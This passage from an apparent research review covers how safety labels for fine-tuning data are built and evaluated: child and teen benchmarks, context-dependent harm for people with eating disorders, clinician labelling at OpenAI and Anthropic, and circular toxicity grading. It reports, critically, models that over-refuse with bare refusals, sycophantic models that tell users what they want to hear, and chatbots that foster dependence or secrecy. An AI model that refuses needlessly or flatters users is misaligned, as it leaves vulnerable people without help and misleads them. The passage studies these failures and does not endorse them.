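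*Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) used a finer scale. It has 100 prompts for ages 7 to 12 and 100 for ages 13 to 17, many adapted from datasets made for adults. Human annotators rated each answer from 0, a firm refusal that gives a reason or suggests a safe alternative, to 5, an answer that encourages the harm. The average share of safe answers ranged from 72% for Mistral 7B to 95% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scale is useful because it separates a bare "I can't help with that" from a refusal that tells the child where to find help, but it is hard to apply. The paper's example of partial compliance with a harmful request warns a teenager against purging and recommends a health professional, which sounds much more like a good refusal.

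### What changes when the model knows the user's age

KIDBench, a benchmark that Arif and colleagues built for ages 7 to 11, tests whether an answer would help the child. It has 500 questions in ten categories, based on situations that parents and teachers described online. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on criteria such as safety, suitable language and emotional support.

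The researchers asked each question in three ways. One version gave no sign that the user was a child, a second included a clue, such as a mention of a school friend, and a third stated in the model's instructions that the user was a child aged 7 to 11. Average scores for the 13 models ranged from 2.74 to 3.31 without any sign of age. A clue raised scores by 0.89 points on average, and a stated age raised them by 1.67. With a stated age, every model scored above 3.8, and Qwen-3.6-27B reached 4.98.

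When no age was stated, the judge marked 88% of answers as unsuitable for a child's stage of development. This is less alarming than it looks, because the models had no indication that the user was a child. The improvement from stating the age is more useful, because it suggests that capable models already have much of the ability to answer children suitably and mainly need an indication that the user is a child.

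Eighty-four percent of the answers to questions about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance. Of 65 answers to children whose parent or relative might be harming them, a quarter told the child to talk to a parent or relative without making sure that this person was safe, and only 31% clearly recommended someone outside the situation. A label based on any mention of "a trusted adult" would count both kinds of answer as good.

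Stating the age also did not stop answers from getting worse during a conversation. In simulated five-question conversations, several of the weaker models lost quality with each turn, and the largest average drop from the first answer was 0.96 points. The models refused more often and answered less warmly, but they rarely became more likely to give harmful content.

Continued pressure from the user can also make a model less safe. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, tested 13 open-weight models on 715 single questions and 100 four-turn conversations. Every model gave answers that made the risk worse on more than half of the questions about meeting online contacts, unfamiliar groups or adults in person. GLM-4-32B, which had the best overall score in the conversations, still failed in 60% of those where the user first built up a relationship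 and then appealed to loyalty or secrecy. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in the situations where a child is most at risk.

### Current models and the parents who judged them

CAREBench has the most recent results for leading models. Its 500 prompts cover 12 areas of risk. In four, the user is a child, and in the other eight, someone is trying to use the model to exploit children. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues tested seven models and counted an answer as a failure if it made the risk more practical or deepened an unhealthy attachment.

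Failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4, while Grok 4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2 each failed on more than 30% of the prompts. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports similar overall results from a separate benchmark, KORA, in which the average model failed in nearly half of the scenarios.

A model's overall failure rate may not reflect how it responds to children who use it themselves. Claude Fable 5 almost never helped with several kinds of exploitation, but it failed on 26% of the prompts in which a child wanted it to replace a therapist and on 17% of those about emotional dependence. GPT-5.5 failed on 56% of the prompts in which a child treated the AI as a person.

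Three language models graded the answers, and the researchers adjusted the grading to match human labels. A clinical psychologist labelled answers about mental illness, therapy and emotional dependence, and a panel of 30 parents labelled the rest. To see how consistent parents are, the researchers had a second parent relabel the answers to 30 prompts. The two parents agreed 78% of the time (kappa 0.53). The automatic grader agreed with parents about equally well (kappa 0.55), so it is roughly as reliable as another parent.

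There are two reasons for caution about the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 had 70% of the weight in the grading and was also one of the models tested, which could favour models that answer similarly. A model that replied to every prompt with "Sorry, I cannot help with that request" would also pass 99.9% of the time. The researchers say that developers should measure needless refusals separately. That refusal is a poor answer to a lonely or frightened child, and a model trained on such labels alone would learn to give it.

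### Who should label, and for what age

Parents are an obvious choice to label answers to children. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), parents wanted a chatbot to behave like a caring adult who asks why the child is asking, offers support and adjusts the explanation to the child's age. They also objected to answers that helped children get around their rules. That objection is reasonable in most families, but a child with a violent parent may need the kind of help that the parent would label as undermining. Developers therefore also need people with experience in child protection. Partly for this reason, the CAREBench team had a practitioner from a child advocacy centre review the prompts about grooming.

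The label should also record the age it applies to. The following labels are illustrative, and a real policy might draw the lines elsewhere.

| Answer | Age 8 | Age 15 | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If you're Superman, jumping off a building makes sense." | Harmful | Acceptable as a joke | Acceptable as a joke |
| A detailed medical account of how contraception works | Too detailed | Acceptable | Acceptable |
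| "Don't tell your parents about us. They wouldn't understand." | Harmful | Harmful | Odd |

With a single column of labels, a developer has to choose between removing health information that is useful to teenagers and keeping jokes that are dangerous for small children. KORA's benchmark avoids this by judging each risk separately for several age groups. The youngest group is 7 to 9. According to KORA's *Risk taxonomy*, children of that age place great trust in authority.

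*SaplingGuard* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing more about the user improves the judgement. The system keeps a profile of a teenager, including age, family situation and current mood. It uses the profile and the latest message to pick likely risks from a list of 36, checks them against the whole conversation and then rewrites risky requests before a chatbot answers them. The test used 276 short conversations and ten invented teenagers. The first step found the right risk 50.8% of the time with the message alone and 63.7% of the time with the profile as well. The full system reduced harmful answers from 17.1% to 5.3%, averaged over nine chatbots.

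The improvement in finding risks is better evidence for using age and background as inputs than the fall in harmful answers, which also reflects the rewriting. Even with the profile, the first step missed the right risk more than a third of the time. A profile of a child's family and moods is also sensitive, and a developer who labels a fine-tuning set will rarely have one. For most training data, anyone labelling it can probably record a rough age group at most.

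### OpenAI's policies for teenagers

A developer does not have to write a children's policy from nothing. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced six labelling policies for content that teenagers see. They cover:

- graphic violence;
- graphic sexual content;
- harmful body ideals and behaviours;
- dangerous activities and challenges;
- romantic or violent role-play;
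- goods and services with an age limit.

OpenAI wrote the policies as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, its classifier that applies written policies to content. The charity Common Sense Media and the organisation everyone.ai advised on them. Anyone can use or change the policies, and they work on stored text as well as live chats, so a developer could use them to classify the examples in a fine-tuning set.

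OpenAI's six policies have large gaps compared with YAIR's categories. They do not cover manipulation, privacy or bad advice, and they cover emotional attachment only in the form of romantic role-play. Everyone.ai has since written its own policy on exclusive relationships with chatbots and overreliance on them. OpenAI calls the six policies a starting point and says they do not include everything it uses internally. The announcement gives no figures for how accurately the classifier applies them.

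OpenAI has also added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and has introduced parental controls and age-estimation software. Age estimation matters for training because a model can apply what it has learned about answering teenagers only if it has some indication that the user is one.

### Fine-tuning a model for children

Arif and colleagues used their scoring system to train a chatbot for children, KIDLlama, from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Six stronger models wrote answers to children's questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro criticised the answers, and the models revised them over two rounds. The researchers kept only answers with full marks on every point, which left 22,097 for training. They also trained a small guard model, KIDGuardLlama, to imitate DeepSeek's scores. The guard model gave the same score as DeepSeek 80%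 of the time and was within one point 96% of the time.

They fine-tuned KIDLlama on the perfect answers first. In a second stage of reinforcement learning, KIDGuardLlama scored the chatbot's new answers and suggested improvements.

DeepSeek's judgements shaped the training data, the reward and the automatic test, so high scores on that test could mean only that KIDLlama had learned to produce answers that DeepSeek rates highly. The human comparison is more convincing. Three annotators compared KIDLlama's answers to 90 questions with those of Qwen-3.6-27B, a much larger model that had scored best in the earlier tests. They preferred KIDLlama in 60% of all judgements and Qwen in 36%. A child psychologist and a second reviewer with training in psychology also preferred KIDLlama, although they found some of its reassurance excessive and wanted clearer advice on what to do. In a small check of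 16 answers, KIDLlama always named a safe person to turn to, such as a teacher or school nurse, while the original Llama never did.

The annotators disagreed fairly often, and no children took part. Still, the result suggests that a small model can learn to answer children well if the labels describe a good answer in enough detail. The training data contained explanations, support and limits, whereas a dataset built from MinorBench's labels would have contained mostly refusals.

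A developer can also rewrite existing data. *CR4T* (2026) proposes turning both unsafe answers and bare refusals into guidance suited to teenagers, because a refusal in an emotional conversation may discourage a teenager from seeking help.

### Why not use a child's standard for everyone

Developers often don't know who is asking, so they might label the whole fine-tuning set as if every user were a child, to be safe. This would disadvantage teenagers most. Jiao, Murali and colleagues warn that too much filtering can deprive adolescents of useful guidance, because they often ask about subjects that adults find uncomfortable. A 15-year-old may need to know how contraception works, whether a partner's behaviour is normal or what happens after someone reports abuse. MinorBench's definition of sexual content includes detailed discussion of reproductive health, with abortion as an example of a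 subject for which children are not ready. If a developer deleted all such answers, the fine-tuning set would have no examples of how to answer an older teenager's questions on these subjects.

Filtering is particularly likely to remove questions about abuse. A teenager who describes what an uncle did will use words that a sexual content classifier flags, and so will a good reply that names it as abuse. Deleting the exchange removes an example of the answer that the next teenager in that position needs. It also does nothing to help the model recognise grooming, which may contain none of those words.

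Adults would also be worse off. Yu and colleagues expect that a classifier built for young people could be too sensitive for adults, and they argue against using one standard for both groups. If YouthSafe had the same error rate on a general fine-tuning set, a developer who deleted everything it flagged would lose about a fifth of the acceptable examples.

The opposite argument is that a child can be harmed if the model mistakes them for an adult and gives an answer suitable for one. This is a good reason to apply the strictest rules, such as those against encouraging secrecy from parents or helping someone to approach a child, to every user. For most other subjects, a developer can keep separate labels for each age group and train the model on several answers to the same question, with the user's age group stated in the instructions. The question about how babies are made would then appear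 with a short, simple answer for an 8-year-old and a fuller one for a 15-year-old. When the age is unknown, the model could give the teenager's version, which leaves out explicit detail but still answers the question. Wang, Liu and colleagues provide a way to score such answers, in which a mechanical refusal gets 0 and only an answer that recognises the risk and offers specific, suitable help gets the full 2 points.

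## Labels and the safety of adults at risk

Whether an answer is safe for a user depends on more than whether they are an adult. "Trust your instincts" is reasonable advice for someone with doubts about a new job, but it could be dangerous for someone who believes the neighbours are reading their mind. "I'm always here for you" may comfort one person after a bad day and give another a reason to stop calling friends. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much of a sleeping pill would be dangerous. The answer is useful safety information for most people, but it could put someone with suicidal thoughts at greater risk.

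Eating disorders are a particularly clear example of the problem. For *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates who specialise in eating disorders. One psychologist said that a chatbot's diet advice might be right for the general population but "just wrong for this population". Another pointed out that a doughnut is a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but could be the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia.

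Labelling policies often leave out dieting advice that can contribute to eating disorders. The first AI safety benchmark from MLCommons had an eating disorder category that explicitly excluded dieting advice and negative body image, both well-documented risk factors. Many other policies put eating disorders under self-harm, which makes it hard to tell how well a classifier handles them. Anthropic tests its models on disordered eating separately.

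### One answer about fasting, two readers

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains the question "How do I start intermittent fasting?" and the answer "Many people eat only between noon and eight. The hunger usually gets easier after a week or so." This is ordinary advice for a healthy adult. But someone recovering from anorexia may treat the eating hours as a strict rule, because rigid thinking is common in the disorder. They may also take the second sentence as encouragement to ignore hunger.

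| Reader | Right label | If the classifier labels it acceptable | If the classifier labels it harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | Acceptable | Correct | Over-flagging |
| Adult recovering from anorexia | Harmful | Missed harm | Correct |

A classifier that receives only the text gets the same input in both cases, so it gives the same score and label. One of the labels must be wrong, whatever the cut-off. A larger model or better training data would not help, because the text does not contain the information needed to tell the cases apart.

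If 20 of every 1,000 people who ask this question are at risk, the label "acceptable" is wrong for those 20 and "harmful" is wrong for the other 980. Under the earlier rule for choosing a cut-off, the developer should delete the answer only if missing a harm is at least 49 times as bad as losing an acceptable example.

A labelling policy can avoid the contradiction by defining harm for an average reader. The classifier's label is then correct under that definition, but the person with anorexia still gets the same advice.

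Real questions often contain clues that the person asking is at risk. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example from an eating disorder forum: "So close to my UGW. How can I lose 20 lbs in a month?" UGW stands for "ultimate goal weight", a term from online eating disorder communities. A classifier that reads the question along with the answer could learn to recognise the term.

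### Scoring answers with and without knowledge of the user

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a label changes when the judge knows who is asking. The researchers put 48 questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. The judge, OpenAI's o3 model, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for an unspecified user and once for the person in a profile.

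Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". With a profile, they scored 5 to 6 for low-vulnerability users and 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for high-vulnerability users. For medium-vulnerability users, the score fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. When o3 rated answers with a profile, its instructions allowed it to subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with strong resources. Up to half of the two-point drop could therefore come from the instructions. No human experts checked the ratings.

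In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the user to the question. The score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, which left a gap of about one point. The facts that professionals considered most relevant worked no better than those that users said they were most likely to mention, and the two lists largely overlapped.

The profiles included age and disabilities, but Kempermann and colleagues report results only by overall vulnerability. Wang and colleagues did not vary age. A developer therefore can't tell from either study how safe the answers are for older people or people with intellectual disabilities, and would have to test this separately.

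Wang and colleagues tested whether models adapt their answers to the user. They gave 97 questions from the forum to three open models, GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, alone and with 16 short invented biographies. Claude graded the answers for the seven kinds of harm that Winecoff and Klyman had identified, such as encouraging disordered behaviour or helping someone hide symptoms.

High-risk ratings were about twice as common without a biography. Biographies that mentioned an eating disorder raised the average safety score by 10 to 14 points out of 100. Only 0.04% of all answers were refusals, so the improvement came from safer advice. Without being told about the disorder, the models had not acted on the clues in the questions. However, they were worse at challenging stereotypes about who develops eating disorders when the biography mentioned one.

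One clinician also rated the answers to 30 of the questions and agreed with Claude on 74% of the ratings. Claude rated the risk lower than the clinician in 18% of cases and higher in 7%, so the scores may underestimate the true risk. The comparison is imperfect because the clinician saw the answers without the questions.

Guard models may fail to use the information they have about a user. In et al. paired 1,507 requests with user profiles that made the requests risky, such as a question from someone with anorexia about how long a person can go without eating. Llama Guard 3 rejected only 5.8% of them. The best of the 18 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%. When told to list what it should avoid for that user before answering, it refused 83.5% and became slightly more willing to help ordinary users. The average refusal rate for the 15 models tested this way rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%.

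### What OpenAI's clinicians labelled

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes labels for three kinds of conversation. One covers signs of psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, including delusions. Another covers suicide and self-harm. The third covers emotional reliance, in which a user becomes attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. (CAREBench tests for a similar dependence in children.)

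For each area, OpenAI wrote a guide that described warning signs and good and bad answers, then used it in training and testing. More than 170 clinicians contributed, for example by writing ideal answers or rating the models' answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 answers from the updated GPT-5 and earlier models.

| Area | Users showing possible signs each week | Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Answers following the guides, before the update | Answers following the guides, after the update |
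|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The last two columns come from an automated test of difficult conversations and compare two versions of GPT-5. These scores partly measure how well the model learned OpenAI's own guides. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence that the answers improved, but OpenAI gives only relative changes. A 39% fall in undesired answers could be from 50% to about 30%, or from 5% to about 3%.

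OpenAI also estimates that undesired answers in real use fell by 65% for the first two areas and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It introduced other safeguards during the same period, so training may not account for all of the improvement, at least for self-harm.

The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If half the answers were undesirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If only a fifth were undesirable, kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. Outsiders can't tell how consistent the labels are without knowing the share of undesirable answers. In either case, one clinician's opinion is a weak basis for a training label.

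These conversations are also hard to find. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 100 in a million. A classifier with 90% recall that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other messages would catch 90 of those 100 and raise about 1,000 false alarms, a precision of about 8%. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the label is used. Anthropic uses a self-harm classifier to show a banner with helplines and other sources of human support. A wrongly flagged user sees an unnecessary banner but can still get an answer, so the cut-off can be much lower than it would be for deleting training examples.

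Anthropic's tests also show why the labels should cover whole conversations, where harm can build up. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer conversations. For its predecessor, Opus 4.1, the figures were 97.2% and 56%, so testing only single messages would have missed most of the improvement.

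### One strict label, labels with context, or a question

The simplest policy is to label every answer as if the reader were at risk. *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what this would remove. An eating disorder clinician on the research team labelled 268 answers from three small models. Even when neither the user nor the request showed any sign of risk, the clinician judged about 30% of the advice from Llama 3.1 and 32% from Gemma 2 unsafe, compared with 4% from Qwen 2.5. Each percentage is based on fewer than 25 answers.

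A strict label makes sense for a service whose users are mostly at risk. In 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association shut down its chatbot Tessa after it began giving weight-loss advice. The company that supplied the technology had replaced vetted answers with a generative model without telling the association. A strict label also makes sense for advice that hardly anyone has a good reason to need, such as how to hide purging from a doctor.

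Filtering does more harm in general fine-tuning data. People preparing for a religious fast need answers too, and moderators who remove too much about eating disorders also remove material that helps people recover. Even the experts Winecoff and Klyman interviewed disagreed on whether weight-loss advice is ever more helpful than harmful.

Adding a warning does not solve the problem. Pucci and colleagues found answers that recommended seeing a specialist but still gave the unsafe advice.

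Labels that account for context apply to the answer and the user together. *PSG-Agent* (2025) proposes a safety filter that gives each answer *y* a risk score *r*<sub>d</sub>(*y* | *U*, *C*) for each kind of harm *d*, given the user's profile *U* and the conversation history *C*. As with children's age groups, a developer could include the fasting question in the fine-tuning set twice with different answers, once by itself and once after the user has mentioned recovering from anorexia.

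OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to use context from earlier messages and conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in difficult tests of long conversations rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The tests focused on cases where the risk became clear only gradually, and OpenAI again gives no absolute rates.

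If the context is missing, the model can ask for it. In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a system that waits to answer until it has enough information about the user. It asked 2.7 questions on average and raised safety scores by 31.6%. Giving six models a full user profile raised the average score from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5, but some of this gain was almost guaranteed because one of the three scoring criteria was how well an answer fitted the user's circumstances.

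Their system needs no retraining, but a developer could also use fine-tuning to teach a model to ask questions first. In its first answer to the fasting question, the model could ask what the fast is for and whether the user has ever had problems with eating. The labels would also have to mark needless questions as worse, or the model might question someone who only wants a pancake recipe. Asking works only if people answer truthfully, and people with eating disorders may hide their illness or not recognise it. The model therefore still has to use other clues.

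### Privacy, wrong guesses and condescension

Labels with context depend on information about people's health, which many would not want a company to store. For training data, developers can largely avoid this by inventing the users, as Kempermann and colleagues did. The problem returns when the finished model needs information about a real person. In rare, high-risk cases, OpenAI writes short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations, which it uses only for serious safety concerns and keeps for a limited time that it does not specify. In 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Asking the user a question is less intrusive than keeping a record, because the user decides what to reveal.

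The model can also draw the wrong conclusion from what it knows about a user. When Wang and colleagues changed only the body mass index in a biography, answers to users with a low index scored about 15 points higher for safety than answers to users with a high one. The gap was 25 points for Qwen. Women got safer answers than men, and white users safer answers than Black or Asian users, though these gaps were generally below five points. This pattern fits the stereotype that eating disorders affect thin white women, and leaves other people with the same illness less protected. Developers can reduce the risk by basing labels on what users say about their eating and feelings, then running paired tests like those for unequal treatment.

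Context can also make a dangerous request look legitimate. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that this can happen when chatbots remember personal details. Pucci and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 complied more often when users claimed professional authority. A cautious policy would let context make a label stricter but never excuse an answer that would be harmful to anyone.

The objection about condescension is harder to answer. For example, In and colleagues count it as a failure if a model helps someone with depression buy the ingredients for a margarita. Many adults with depression would reasonably resent a refusal, which does nothing for their depression. People with intellectual disabilities and older people may have even more reason to object, because others often wrongly assume that they can't make their own decisions.

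Too little pushback is also dangerous, especially for someone with delusions. Anthropic had its models continue older conversations in which Claude may have told users what they wanted to hear, and checked whether the models changed course. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately in 37% of cases and Opus 4.5 in only 10%. The conversations were a broad set, not selected for bad answers, so some may have needed no correction. Anthropic attributes the difference partly to an emphasis on pushback in Haiku's training, though users could find this pushback excessive.

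Developers reply that extra caution need not make ordinary conversations worse. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without safety summaries, and Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests related to suicide and self-harm. But a model could still often treat a small group of people as fragile without much effect on these averages.

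A better label would reflect how much an answer helps as well as how careful it is. Winecoff and Klyman suggest that a clinician might answer a patient who asks, "Why do I need this many calories?" by acknowledging the patient's uncertainty and asking what nourishment means to them. A developer could use such replies as the preferred answers in training, and both the bare refusal and the calorie calculation as rejected ones.

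## Testing the fine-tuned model independently of its labeller

A developer who cleans a fine-tuning set with a classifier often uses the same classifier to grade the trained model. This is convenient, but if the classifier missed a kind of harm in the training data, it will probably miss it again in the model's answers.

### How errors disappear at both ends

Suppose a model trained on uncleaned data gives 100 toxic answers to 1,000 test prompts. Half are insults and half are polite stereotypes. The classifier catches 90% of the insults and 10% of the stereotypes. The developer deletes every training example it flags, trains the model again and repeats the test. (The numbers are invented and leave out wrong flags.)

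| | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 50 | 5 | 90% |
| Polite stereotypes | 50 | 45 | 10% |
| All toxic answers | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Toxic answers the classifier flags | 50 | 9 | 82% |

Measured by the classifier, cleaning removed four-fifths of the problem, but it actually removed half. The classifier's scores can also hide over-flagging. If it wrongly flags reclaimed slurs, deleting them from the training data makes the model less likely to write them, so the model's score improves even though it is no safer.

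Hartmann and colleagues describe this circularity in research that relied on Perspective. Of the 241 papers they reviewed, some used Perspective to filter training data or evaluate language models, and 83 tested Perspective itself. When those 83 papers used toxicity benchmarks, the labels usually came from the annotation scheme behind Perspective's training data. High agreement with these labels shows that Perspective learned the scheme, but not that the scheme captures toxicity.

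The review assigns each paper only one use of Perspective, so it does not show how many papers used it both to filter training data and to evaluate the model. The same circularity can arise across papers, when one team trains a model on Perspective-filtered data and another team evaluates that model with Perspective.

Welbl and colleagues filtered their training data with Perspective because it most closely matched the automatic test. For a second method, which filtered the model's output, they used a separate classifier to avoid this overlap. But they trained it on Civil Comments, a dataset labelled by raters for Jigsaw, which also developed Perspective, so the two classifiers applied a similar standard of toxicity. Human raters found the treated models less toxic, so the circular test was right that toxicity had fallen. It was a poor guide to how much remained, because of the false alarms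 described earlier.

### Where the labels for DExperts came from

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) developed DExperts, a method for making a language model less toxic. They fine-tuned two helper models on comments that people had labelled for a Jigsaw competition. The "anti-expert" learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic, and the "expert" from about 1.4 million that no annotator had called toxic. Hartmann and colleagues give DExperts as an example of training on Perspective's labels, but the original paper describes training on these human labels.

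The helpers then steer a third model as it writes. If *p* is that model's probability for the next token, and *p*<sup>+</sup> and *p*<sup>−</sup> are the expert's and the anti-expert's, the method chooses tokens in proportion to

*p* × (*p*<sup>+</sup> / *p*<sup>−</sup>)<sup>α</sup>.

Liu and colleagues used α = 2, which divides a word's weight by 16 when the anti-expert assigns it four times the probability that the expert does.

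One of the methods compared with DExperts continued GPT-2's training on the 2% of web documents that Perspective rated least toxic. Perspective then rated 25 continuations of each harmless prompt from every method. At least one continuation was rated toxic for 52% of prompts with untreated GPT-2, 36% with the model trained on Perspective's selection and 13% with DExperts. DExperts, which was based on human labels, therefore did better than the method with the most circular test.

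The test of DExperts still wasn't fully independent, because Jigsaw supplied both the labelled comments used to train the anti-expert and Perspective, the classifier that graded the output. If Jigsaw's annotators tended to overlook polite stereotypes, DExperts would not learn to suppress them and Perspective would not learn to flag them.

Liu and colleagues also had crowd workers compare pairs of continuations. The workers rated DExperts as less toxic 10% more often than they rated GPT-2 as less toxic. This result is hard to compare with the fall from 52% to 13%, though it looks like a much smaller improvement. Perspective's figure depends on the worst of 25 continuations, while the workers saw randomly chosen ones, most of which were probably harmless with either model.

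### A perfect score in the replication

In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) repeated the test with a smaller GPT-2 and the original helper models. On RealToxicityPrompts, the share of continuations that Perspective scored as toxic fell from 4.2% to zero, which they report as 100% safety. On prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of implicit hate, 98.5% of continuations passed.

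The perfect score partly reflects an easier test, because Surana and colleagues generated one continuation per prompt instead of 25. If each continuation independently has a 0.5% chance of being toxic, a model would fail 0.5% of prompts with one continuation each. With 25, the chance of at least one toxic continuation rises to 1 − 0.995<sup>25</sup>, or 12%, close to the original result of 13%.

The ToxiGen result is harder to interpret because Perspective often misses implicit hate, and a continuation may have passed only for that reason. If Perspective caught one in five hateful continuations and flagged nothing wrongly, the 1.5% it flagged would correspond to a true rate of 7.5%. The study also has no ToxiGen result for GPT-2 without DExperts, so it does not show how much the method helped there. Surana and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation should ideally have used several classifiers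 and human annotators. The replication also reused the original helper models, so it did not test whether new training labels would give the same result.

### When the grader changes

A test can also go wrong because someone retrains the grader. The rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts mentioned earlier comes from *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023), which compared scores from February 2023 with the published ones from 2020. The paper reports a 49% fall in toxic prompts, although its own counts (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%.

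Many of the changes were improvements. The toxicity score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one that began by explaining what arthropods are fell from 0.84 to 0.11. But even when the classifier improves, old and new scores can't be compared. A new method scored in 2023 would tend to look less toxic than a baseline scored in 2020, even if both had produced the same text.

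Pozzobon and colleagues found this problem in published comparisons. They rescored the saved outputs of 37 models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that was then about six months old. On its main toxicity measure, 13 models got a different score and 24 changed rank, with one OpenAI model rising from 35th to 23rd place. For UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier, rescoring lowered the average score of the worst continuation from 33.2% to 23.6%. UDDIA's published comparison with older methods had used scores copied from the DExperts paper.

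Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish the model's outputs with the scores and the scoring date, and to rescore older outputs before comparing them with new ones. A benchmark that keeps adding models should also have a fixed control set of texts. If the control set's scores change, the outputs of all earlier models need rescoring.

Nobody will be able to rescore text with Perspective after it closes. Hartmann and colleagues' archive contains Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. A developer can run a new classifier on the same texts to see where it differs from Perspective, or to find the cut-off at which it flags the same share of them. These comparisons help relate new results to old ones, but they do not show which classifier is right.

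Researchers cannot use the archive to score a new model's answers or to recover the scores that earlier versions of Perspective gave. Hartmann and colleagues collected the archive's scores between May and August 2026, and Perspective provides no version number, so the scores could come from more than one version. The archive contains record identifiers instead of texts, so users have to find the texts in the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be available. Anyone who needs Perspective scores for a model's saved answers has to collect them before 31 December.

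### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If a developer knows how often a judge (the classifier or language model that grades the answers) is wrong, they can estimate the true rate of toxic answers. With the same symbols as before (*b* for the true rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of acceptable answers flagged), the share of all answers that the judge flags is

*q* = *br* + (1 − *b*)*f*,

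and solving for *b* gives

*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models.

Suppose the judge flags 4% of answers and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones. If its recall is 70%, the true rate of unacceptable answers is 0.02 / 0.68, or 2.9%. If its recall is 20%, the true rate is 0.02 / 0.18, or 11%. Readers of a report that gives only the 4% therefore can't tell which of these rates is correct.

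The false-flag rate matters as much when toxic answers are rare. If the developer measures it on 500 acceptable answers and gets 2%, the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points. With 70% recall, the corrected rate could be from about 1% to 5%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the recall.

The formula also fails if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge with about 20% recall that checked conversations with automated transaction agents. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, so the corrected rate was zero or below, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

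More seriously, fine-tuning can change the judge's recall. In the first example, the classifier caught 50 of the 100 toxic answers before cleaning, or 50%. Afterwards it caught only 9 of 50, or 18%, because most of the remaining toxic answers were stereotypes. If the developer corrected the new result with the old recall, the estimate would be 0.9% / 0.5 = 1.8%, but the true rate is 5%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this kind of mistake can reverse a comparison between two models. In a test on biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's uncorrected grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. The judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers than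 Gemma's, so one set of error rates could not fit both.

These were exam answers, but the same thing can happen with toxicity. A developer should have people label answers from both the original and the fine-tuned model, and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model. Fiedler recommends reporting those rates with their confidence intervals, along with *r* − *f*, the denominator of the correction. When this difference is small, errors in the other numbers cause much larger errors in the corrected result.

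Another method, PPI++, starts from the toxicity rate in the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust it. Suppose people find that 3% of 400 answers are toxic. The judge flags 5% of those 400 but 4% of a larger set of 10,000, which suggests that the small sample was slightly more toxic than average. If the judge's grades get a weight of 0.5, the estimate becomes 3% + 0.5 × (4% − 5%) = 2.5%. A poor judge gets a weight near zero, which leaves the human result almost unchanged. PPI++ did best overall in Fiedler's tests, although most of its intervals on biology missed the true difference.

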